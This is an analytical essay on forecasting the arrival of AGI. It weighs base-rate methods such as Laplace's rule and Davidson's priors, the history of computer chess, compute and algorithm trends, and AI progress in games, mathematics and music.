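Adding other people's forecasts helps less than it might seem to. In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Partly for this reason, Muehlhauser declined to draw strong conclusions from any pattern in the forecasts.

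The same discount applies to optimists. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They consider this shared movement a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But the people answering the surveys, trading in the markets and building the models mostly follow the same news. The November forecasters all agreed on 2027 largely because they had relied on the same METR report.

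Sarma and colleagues also point out that too few forecasts in the field have known outcomes to show which forecasters are reliable. Anyone checking the experts' record therefore has to use old cases such as Simon and Newell's. That is a reason to be unsure how far to trust today's experts, but the 1958 forecasts are still weak evidence about them.

### Counting the years without AGI

Another approach is to count how long people have been trying and ignore what anyone predicted. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and take the proportion of successes, so after s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

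Without the imaginary success, the rule would give a probability of zero to anything that has never happened. If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the following year. Davidson calculated that it gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson did not believe the 20% figure, because of what the same rule would have implied in 1956. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the rule implies that those at the Dartmouth workshop should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Even Simon was less optimistic. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, and people knew this in 1956.

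The answer also depends on how one divides time into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will be quiet. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that does not require trials. After T years without success, it puts the chance of success in the next t years at t/(T + t). For AGI, with 70 years gone, that gives a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten. But they warn that the formula is too optimistic when there was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

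Davidson's solution was to choose a more sensible starting point. Laplace's one imaginary success and one imaginary failure amount to a 50% chance in the first year. If the chance in the first year is p instead, the record should start with one imaginary success and 1/p − 1 imaginary failures, so a first-year chance of 1 in 300 means 299 imaginary failures. Real failures then add to the imaginary ones. After n failed years, the chance of success within the next m years is

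m / (1/p − 1 + n + m).

The table compares the formula's estimate for the ten years from 1956 with its estimate for the ten years from 2026, after 70 failures.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Next ten years, seen from 1956 | Next ten years, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 90.9% | 12.3% |

Seventy years of failure should greatly lower the estimate of someone who began very optimistic, but barely change that of someone who always expected AGI to take centuries. Davidson concluded that the failures so far are a good reason not to be very confident that AGI is near, but cannot by themselves justify a very low probability. In his analysis, a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 had to come mainly from expecting, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

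The answer therefore depends on p, which Davidson could only estimate loosely. Davidson defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson compared this goal with four kinds of event: scientific fields achieving ambitious aims, the technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020, inventions that transformed work and society, and mathematicians settling well-known conjectures. The first kind seemed the most relevant. Davidson listed eleven such successes, which took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. Davidson put p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central guess of 1 in 300, and called all the supporting arguments fairly weak.

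### Counting effort instead of years

Counting calendar years takes no account of how fast the effort going into AI is growing. Davidson therefore also tried counting a trial as each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had worked on AI, or each 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. These were the estimates in 2021 for AGI by the end of 2036:

| What counts as one trial | Low | Central | High |
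|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research effort in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 25% |

The estimates rise because effort was growing fast. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades, whereas American research as a whole had historically grown by about 4%. Computation was getting cheaper while companies were spending more on it. Davidson considered budgets from $100 million to $100 billion for the largest system in 2036. The faster effort grows, the more 1% increases fit into each year, so both measures give many attempts in the years up to 2036. After combining all three measures and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

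The estimate also depends on the year in which the count begins. One of Davidson's alternatives starts in 2000, roughly when a computer comparable in power to the human brain first became affordable, and so leaves out the whole period of the 1958 forecasts. With that start and a high value of p, the estimate for 2036 rises to 12% when counting years, 25% when counting research effort and 28% when counting computation.

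A sceptic can also use the method to get a much lower number. Suppose AGI requires solving several unrelated problems that researchers have worked on since 1956 without success. Laplace's original rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one such problem remained, 4% if two did and 0.8% if three did. Davidson left this version out of the main estimate because it requires controversial assumptions about how far AI research has got. It also assumes that solving one problem is no evidence of how hard the others are, which Davidson called fairly unrealistic.

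One commenter on the forum LessWrong called the approach useless, arguing that there was never a clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. The assumption that AGI was as likely in 1957 as in any later year is certainly unrealistic. Davidson tested a version in which researchers must complete several steps, which makes early success almost impossible, and adjusted it to give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years as the simple version. After about fifty years, the yearly chances in the two versions were within a factor of two of each other.

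The method's more serious weakness is that it ignores how close researchers are to AGI and how quickly they are approaching it. Laplace's sunrise calculation has a similar weakness. As Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains, 5,000 years of sunrises gave Laplace odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but nobody who understands how the sun works would now calculate the odds by counting past sunrises.

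In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the method's near-term probabilities too high, since the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 cut the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. At the end of 2026 the omitted evidence supports a higher estimate. To move from the table's 2.6% to 30% for the same ten years, a person must think that today's AI systems are about sixteen times as likely to exist if AGI is that close as if it is not. Starting from 5.6%, the factor is about seven. Whether the evidence is that strong depends on current AI, not on the number of years since 1956.

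Someone who has already counted the years without AGI should not also count the failed forecasts of AGI. If there was no AGI between 1956 and 2026, every forecast that put it in that period was bound to fail, so those failures add no information about how hard AGI is. Suppose a sceptic starts with p at 1 in 100, uses the 70 empty years to lower the estimate from 9.2% to 5.6%, and then halves the result because so many predictions of AGI have failed. The halving is a mistake because it counts the same 70 years again. The failed forecasts can still affect how far the sceptic trusts forecasters, but that doesn't change the estimate, which came from counting years and did not rely on forecasters.

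### Correcting the date

Many people would skip the probabilities and simply move the forecast later. AI researchers predicted that chess would take ten years and it took nearly forty, so a forecast from AI researchers today should presumably be pushed back too. But there are two obvious ways to do this. We could multiply the predicted wait by about 4, the ratio of chess's actual wait to its predicted one, or add about 29.5 years, the length of chess's overrun.

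For a forecast made in November 2026 of something one year away, roughly the position of Lifland and colleagues on the superhuman AI researcher, multiplying gives late 2030 and adding gives 2057. The gap between the methods varies with the length of the forecast:

| Predicted wait from November 2026 | Multiplying by chess's ratio | Adding chess's overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2030 | 2057 |
| 5 years | 2046 | 2061 |
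| 10 years | 2066 | 2066 |
| 20 years | 2105 | 2076 |

The methods must agree at ten years because that was the length of the chess forecast, so that forecast cannot show which method is right. Only forecasts of other lengths can, and few good forecasts cover long periods. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge.

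Multiplying the estimate makes sense if forecasters misjudge the speed of the work. A builder who thinks a job will go twice as fast as it does will be a week late on a small job and months late on a large one. Adding a fixed delay makes sense if forecasters overlook an obstacle that takes a certain time to clear, however close the goal appears. A builder who forgets to apply for planning permission loses the same three months on a porch as on a house.

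Computer chess overran a ten-year forecast, based on the programs and machines of the 1950s, by 29.5 years. Adding 29.5 years to a forecast made in 2026 assumes that AI research now faces a hidden delay of the same size. There may well be an obstacle that today's forecasters haven't noticed, but the history of chess is no reason to expect it to last as long.

Adding the overrun also fails as an event approaches. Suppose someone had predicted in May 1996 that a computer would beat the world chess champion within a year. Adding 29.5 years would have moved the date to November 2026, and multiplying would have moved it to the spring of 2000. Deep Blue won in May 1997. Anyone who always added the overrun could never predict an event in AI less than 29 years ahead, even if it was due the next day.

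Short-term AI forecasts also miss, but usually by much less than the 1958 predictions did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that some forecasters expected the best score on a standard coding test to reach about 90% by the end of 2025, and it reached about 80%. Correcting that forecast by the three decades the 1958 predictions were off would not have made it more accurate.

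Multiplying is therefore the better correction for forecasts of a few years, though 4 is probably too large a multiplier. It comes from one case, which people remember because it was so late. A fair ratio would have to come from many forecasts, including those that came true on time and those that nobody wrote about.

Even the full factor of 4 delays the shortest forecasts by only a few years. It moves a superhuman AI researcher from late 2027 to late 2030, which is still less than five years away. A forecast of AGI itself in five years moves much further, to 2046.

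## Why were the milestones late, and do the same causes still apply?

Moving an AGI forecast later because chess was late makes sense only if whatever delayed chess still applies. The cause of the delay is easier to examine for chess than for the other 1958 milestones, because people recorded how fast the machines were and how well they played, and some of the old programs still run.

### How slow the machines were

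A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead. It considers each move it could make, each possible reply, each answer to that reply, and so on, then scores the positions at the end. The number of positions grows very quickly with each turn. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) point out in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that if each player always had 10 moves to choose from, looking four turns ahead would mean scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean scoring a million. A real position has about 35 legal moves.

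Around the time of Simon's talk, Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM wrote the first complete chess program. According to the website History of Information, it could beat an inexperienced player. The program could not search every line of play, so it examined only the seven most promising moves at each turn and looked four turns ahead. It took about eight minutes to examine the resulting 2,800 positions, or roughly six a second. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in 1997, nearly 35 million times as many.

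An increase of that size is 25 doublings. Over the actual wait of 39 and a half years, that is one doubling every 19 months. To reach that speed by November 1967, computers would have had to double in speed every five months.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a player 200 points above an opponent should score about three points out of four. Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or about 73 points per doubling. At that rate, 25 doublings correspond to about 1,800 points, roughly the gap between a beginner and a world champion. Six doublings, about the number expected in ten years at the average pace, correspond to only about 440 points. In 1967, the forecast's deadline, MacHack became the first program to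 play in a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four.

Simon and Newell, however, expected good heuristics to make an enormous search unnecessary, so they were not counting on speed. Their own chess program, written with J. C. Shaw, tried to imitate how grandmasters think and took more than an hour over each move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Deep Blue, by contrast, won by searching an enormous number of positions.

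### Forecasts that followed a trend

Predicting the date became much easier once programs had ratings. AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies to improve AI forecasts, found in *Historic trends in chess AI* that the best engine's rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, with no single jump equal to ten years of normal progress. Anyone could estimate when a computer would become champion by extending that trend to the human champion's rating. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did this in a 1990 book and expected a computer champion by about the end of the decade, slightly later than Deep Blue's actual win.

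In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, AI Impacts reproduces a similar chart by Stephen Coles. The chart's data seem to stop around 1993, and AI Impacts judges the part after that to be about right. It also reproduces a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but could not find the source of the numbers.

Computer-chess researchers extrapolated from speed instead. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, found that each doubling of speed added about 100 rating points. He later said he had estimated that a machine looking 12 or 13 turns ahead could compete for the world title. Deep Blue looked about 12 turns ahead on average.

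When planning their hardware, Deep Blue's designers assumed that a tenfold increase in speed was worth 200 rating points. Their previous machine examined 3 to 5 million positions a second and was about 200 points weaker than Kasparov, so by that rule they needed a machine ten times as fast. They built one at least forty times as fast and won narrowly.

People remember these forecasts partly because they were right, and most of them looked only a few years ahead. But the forecasters also had information that nobody had in 1957. They knew how fast programs were improving and how far the programs still were below the champion's rating.

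### Separating the machines from the ideas

Programs improved along with computers. The most valuable idea in computer chess was alpha-beta search, in which the program rejects a move once it finds one strong reply and skips the other replies. With 35 possible moves at every turn, a full search twelve turns deep would have taken Deep Blue more than 500 years. In the best case, alpha-beta search cuts that to about 20 seconds. Researchers had worked out the method by the early 1960s and MacHack used it, so the failure in 1967 did not happen for lack of that particular idea.

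The contribution of all the other ideas is harder to measure, because faster computers and better ideas arrived together. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess programs' performance, but some of that 88% reflects better ideas.

A better test is to run programs on computers from a different decade. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the forum user hippke, estimates how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine of 2016, would play on older hardware. hippke ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played older engines and slowed-down copies of itself, then mapped its performance at each speed to processors from different years.

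Stockfish reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, which predates Deep Blue's victory by three years and lets Stockfish examine only a few thousand positions a second. The newer ideas were worth at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. hippke thought the estimates of computing power might be off by 20%, which hardly matters for effects this large.

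Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then suggested also trying the reverse in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Running an old engine on new hardware shows how much of the improvement faster machines could have produced without new ideas. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran two versions of this experiment. In the first, Rebel 6, a strong engine from the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern computer, drawing 18 and losing the rest. The second compared two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart.

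| Old and new engine | Increase in computing power | Total rating gain | Gain from hardware | Gain from ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | About 200 times | 1,215 | 274 (23%) | 941 (77%) |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 8 times | 379 | 189 (50%) | 190 (50%) |

Rebel gained about half as many points from its new computer as the figure of 242 per tenfold increase would suggest, mainly because each doubling is worth less than the one before. An engine from 2013 gained about 300 points from a doubling when it examined 2,000 positions per move, but only about 80 when it examined 2 million. Old programs soon stop benefiting from faster machines, and new ideas partly work by making use of the extra speed. hippke therefore warned against quoting a fixed percentage of the improvement as due to ideas, since that percentage grows with the number of years between the engines.

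None of these experiments goes back to the 1950s, but they allow a rough estimate of how much of the delay came from slow machines and how much from missing ideas. Stockfish 8 needed about 68 million instructions a second to match Kasparov. The fastest computers of 1967 ran at a few million, so even a program containing every idea discovered by 2016 would probably have missed Simon and Newell's deadline. Supercomputers were fast enough by the late 1970s. On this estimate, slow machines account for roughly the first ten years of the overrun and missing ideas for the next twenty.

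That probably gives too much weight to ideas. Nobody could have written Stockfish in 1977, because its programmers improve it by having it play vast numbers of test games, which requires fast computers. hippke also found that the modern engine's advantage shrank on very slow machines. So the lack of computing power in the 1970s also held back the ideas.

Chess may not be a good guide to the rest of AI, either. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that chess is far from a typical problem, and that its unusually long history means progress was unusually slow.

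### The first-step fallacy

Slow machines and missing ideas explain why chess took so long, but not why Simon and Newell expected it to be quick. One explanation is the first-step fallacy, the assumption that early success on a simple problem is the start of continuous progress toward the final goal. Mitchell illustrated it with the monkey and the moon. The name comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Muehlhauser considers the most substantive critic of early AI.

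Early AI had plenty of examples that supported this criticism. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively in 1974, but a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the methods behind them didn't seem to work on larger problems. Machine translation had already followed the same pattern. In 1966 an advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to soon, and the American government cancelled the field's funding.

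The game tree suggests why this kept happening. A method that tries every possibility can solve a problem with a few dozen of them, but that success is almost no evidence that the method will work on a problem with billions.

Chess itself doesn't fit the fallacy well, though. Progress from Bernstein's program to Deep Blue was continuous, since both looked ahead and scored positions, and ratings climbed fairly steadily in between. Simon and Newell were right that chess programs could reach world-champion level, but they underestimated how long it would take. The fallacy does fit the belief of the time that mastering chess would bring machines close to general intelligence, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

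This objection applies less to today's AI systems, because researchers test them on many tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many tests into one score, and a system that could only play chess would do very badly on it. A rising score is therefore much better evidence of general progress than a rising chess rating.

It is not conclusive evidence, because the index covers only abilities that people can turn into tests. If AGI also requires abilities that are hard to test, such as managing a project for a year, the score could keep rising while AI still lacked them. Testing is also becoming harder in general. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

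Today's forecasters also cannot get a date for AGI from a steadily rising score on the index, because nobody knows what score would amount to AGI. The chess forecasters of the 1990s had a known target in Kasparov's rating.

### Computing power and algorithms in 2026

Computing power is growing much faster for AI now than it did for chess. Chess programs' computing power grew by about 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took seven years. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or tenfold every two and a half years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one covers individual programs and the other a whole industry, but the difference is large. A shortage of computing power could still delay AGI if AGI needs far more than companies can build.

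Better methods matter at least as much. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations each to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies also need it for experiments and producing training data.

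In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also published Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure that AI companies usually keep secret. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and an unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November 2026. OpenAI published its own figures, on a different scale, in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

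This doesn't mean that AGI is approaching seven times faster. METR found no comparable acceleration in the capabilities index. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

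So neither cause of the chess delay is holding AI back in the same way today, but these trends could still slow down. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes training small models with the public datasets and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Companies cannot keep collecting new internet text forever, and if text written by AI turns out to be a poor substitute, the main source of this progress will run out. Patel and Han had no particular reason to expect that, and they warned that data quality may matter less for large models.

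Another risk, similar to what happened in chess, is that if companies stopped adding computing power, they would probably get less out of new algorithms as well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small systems and much more in large ones. Davidson mainly asks whether AI could speed up its own development without more computing power, and guesses that this dependence on scale would slow that process only slightly.

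### Obstacles that nobody has foreseen

Measured trends cannot rule out a problem that has not appeared yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes this argument in his November 2026 essay *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, with steam power as his main example. From 1712, steam engines pumped water out of mines, and they later powered factories, trains and ships. From 1884, steam turbines generated electricity. But steam lost to petrol in cars and was no use for aeroplanes, and by about 1900 it had stopped driving new inventions. Brooks thinks neural networks and reinforcement learning may "run out of steam" in the same way, but says nobody knows when.

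This is a good reason not to be certain that AGI is near, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive. A method can stop producing advances after it has already done the job in question, and people kept finding new uses for steam for nearly two hundred years. Transport also kept improving after steam stopped improving, because petrol engines were ready to replace it.

Brooks's other maxim is that "things don't work until they do", meaning that new technologies take decades of work to become practical. Steam engines had been in use for more than fifty years before a separate condenser made them efficient enough to power factories. If today's methods stall before AGI and their replacement is still at an early stage, the delay could be very long. LeCun, who considers large language models a dead end, expects something like that stall.

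AI companies have already been through a small version of such a change. Three successive Claude models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost identical pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from 130 to 140.5. The improvement came from the later stages of training. Pretraining loss then began to fall again.

That replacement was ready because researchers had been working on reinforcement learning for decades. Someone who expects AGI within five years has to believe either that current methods will be enough or that whatever else is needed is already well advanced. AI that speeds up research could shorten the wait for a new method, but only if researchers, or the AI, can work out what is missing.

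## How fast were the milestones surpassed once they were reached?

Some people accept that the 1958 forecasts came true late, but argue that machines surpassed people soon after matching them. If that is the usual pattern, AI that performs like a mediocre professional today could overtake the best professionals within a year or two, and decades of disappointment would be a poor guide to future progress. This argument depends on how long machines take to get from a beginner's level to that of the best person alive.

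### Chess and other games

The first chess programs played about as well as a human beginner, with an Elo rating of around 800. According to AI Impacts, programs took about 49 years to get from there to superhuman level, and about 11 more to reach the best level known in 2020.

Those 49 years end around 2006 rather than in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue won by only 3.5 points to 2.5, and IBM then retired it without a rematch. The leading players remained competitive with programs for several more years. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as world champion, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew matches with two other programs in 2003. In late 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik without losing a game, and champions largely stopped playing such matches.

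*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* traces the rating of the best chess program for ordinary computers on a Swedish rating list. That rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to above any human's by 2005, by which time the winning program no longer needed a special machine.

Machines needed about forty years to beat a chess champion and about nine more to become near-certain winners. The second stage was shorter because it covered a smaller range of ratings; ratings rose at a fairly steady rate throughout the later part of this period. The human range, from 800 to the record of 2882, covers about 2,080 points, while a player rated just 400 points above the champion should score ten points out of eleven. A program that improves at a constant rate therefore needs only about a fifth as long to go from champion to near-certain winner as it needed to go from beginner to champion, which is eight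 years if the first stage took forty.

Engines have kept improving since. The best now have ratings above 3500, which would give the strongest human player in history about three points in a hundred games, nearly all from draws. (That is approximate, because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other.)

Draughts followed a similar course. A computer already played a fair game in 1957, as Simon told his audience. In 1994 the program Chinook took the title of man-machine world champion when Marion Tinsley, the greatest player of the time, withdrew because of illness after six draws. In 2007 Chinook's creators proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw and that their program could never lose.

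AI Impacts (2020) also collected measurements for other tasks, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives the details for Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years, ending in 2017 |
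| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Progress on the photograph test looks much faster, but it covers a much smaller part of the range of human skill, because untrained adults are already extremely good at recognising objects but terrible at chess.

Go programs far surpassed the best human players very quickly after reaching their level. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016. By October 2017 DeepMind had a successor, trained only by playing against itself, that beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. Yet a program that is far better than any professional in ordinary play can still have a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 out of 15 games against a leading Go program by using a weakness that another computer program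 had discovered.

Games therefore support only half of the reply. Machines surpassed the best human players within about a decade of matching them, but took thirty to fifty years to progress from beginner to champion level. If AGI followed the same course, AI could be as good as an average professional for a long time before it matched the best.

### Mathematics

Progress was slower in mathematics. After a program settled the Robbins problem in 1996, computers kept helping mathematicians with calculations and long lists of cases, but for almost thirty years they rarely settled a well-known open question by themselves. Anyone who expected many more such proofs to follow soon after 1996 would have been as wrong as Simon and Newell were in 1958.

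The change came from language models. In 2021, OpenAI's best system for the purpose solved just over half of a set of primary-school word problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest competition for school pupils, and in 2025 systems from both DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Its project timeline records that in October 2025 mathematicians resolved one of Erdős's problems with a formal proof that they had an AI write.

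Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. By October, Todd adds, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Most AI researchers had expected it to take decades longer to solve even one of the most famous ones.

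Three of the results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. One-line newspaper summaries make it unclear how much of each problem AI has solved.

| Problem | What AI has helped to prove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | A smoothly pushed fluid can break down in finite time | The numerical part of a proof for a fluid that nothing pushes |
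| Riemann hypothesis | The whole hypothesis, and a generalisation of it | A proof that people can read |
| Yang–Mills existence and mass gap | The quantum theory exists in four dimensions | The mass gap |

The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, not as separate molecules. The prize question is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The official version lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them is enough. Under A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth, and under C and D, a fluid under a smooth outside force can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D. It found a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches long and thin, and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

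About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem at once, exchanging messages and running code. They had the proof 88 hours after OpenAI started the first copy, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, gave groups of agents different statements to prove, and passed useful ideas between groups. They moved most of the agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group solved a simpler version without viscosity in about 50 hours.

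Many mathematicians cared more about the case in which a fluid breaks down without an external force. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof of this case, which Williams describes as stronger than OpenAI's result. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their 79-page paper relies on a numerical calculation they had not released by the next day. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists that day's results by how well mathematicians had digested them. A proof for fluids without viscosity comes first, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written for human readers as well as in Lean.

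The Riemann hypothesis was last on the list. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how far the number of primes below any given size can differ from a simple estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to settle it, though the attempt produced a smaller new result. Alpöge and Claude had a proof three months later.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and verifying it requires checking both the steps and the final statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers did both within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independently written programs checked every step, and two more programs confirmed that the final line matched a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had already vetted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*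 (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 files, all of which passed.

Nobody can yet explain the Riemann hypothesis proof in ordinary mathematical language. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Claude also shares the credit for the proof with Alpöge, who steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore better evidence of what AI can do without a mathematician guiding each stage.

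Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry forces inside the atom, including gluons, which hold quarks together in protons and neutrons. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and physicists have used it successfully for decades (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). The million-dollar prize requires a proof that the quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero (the mass gap). *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved the existence part on 9 September and that OpenAI finished the computer check on 16 October. The prize is still on offer (Antipov, 2026, *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*).

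OpenAI announced two other results on the same day. One settled the Kakeya conjecture, a question about how small a region can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. The other disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any computer program can solve certain logical puzzles. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis.

General language models went from primary-school word problems in 2021 to the Riemann hypothesis in about five years, roughly a tenth of the time chess programs took to cross their range. If measured from Simon and Newell's theorem prover of the 1950s, progress to the Riemann hypothesis took about seventy years, which is slower than chess. The five-year figure describes how fast current methods improve, so it is more relevant to someone who thinks those methods will lead to AGI. The seventy-year figure is more relevant to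 someone who thinks AGI needs a new method, because it includes the time it took to find the current ones.

### Music and psychology

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach and two in his style, one by a music professor and the other by EMI, a program written by the composer David Cope. Most listeners thought EMI's piece was the real Bach. But EMI recombined patterns from scores that Cope had chosen and prepared, so it needed a skilled composer to run it.

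Anyone can now type a sentence and get a finished song, with singing. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos reported a test in which 9,000 people in eight countries heard three tracks, and 97% failed to identify correctly which ones were entirely AI-generated. Someone guessing at random on each track would fail seven times out of eight, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds, but the listeners still couldn't reliably hear the difference.

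AI songs also reached the charts that month. "Walk My Walk", credited to an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's US chart of country song downloads. So few people still buy downloads that about 3,000 sales were enough. Xania Monet, an AI singer with lyrics by a human poet, reached one of Billboard's radio charts.

The 1958 forecast required music with aesthetic value, which neither listening tests nor charts measure. Listening tests measure whether people can tell that a machine made the music, and charts measure whether people will pay for it or listen to it. Many mediocre human songs pass both tests, and a machine's song could too. Music therefore has no arrival date that we could use to measure how quickly machines pass a milestone.

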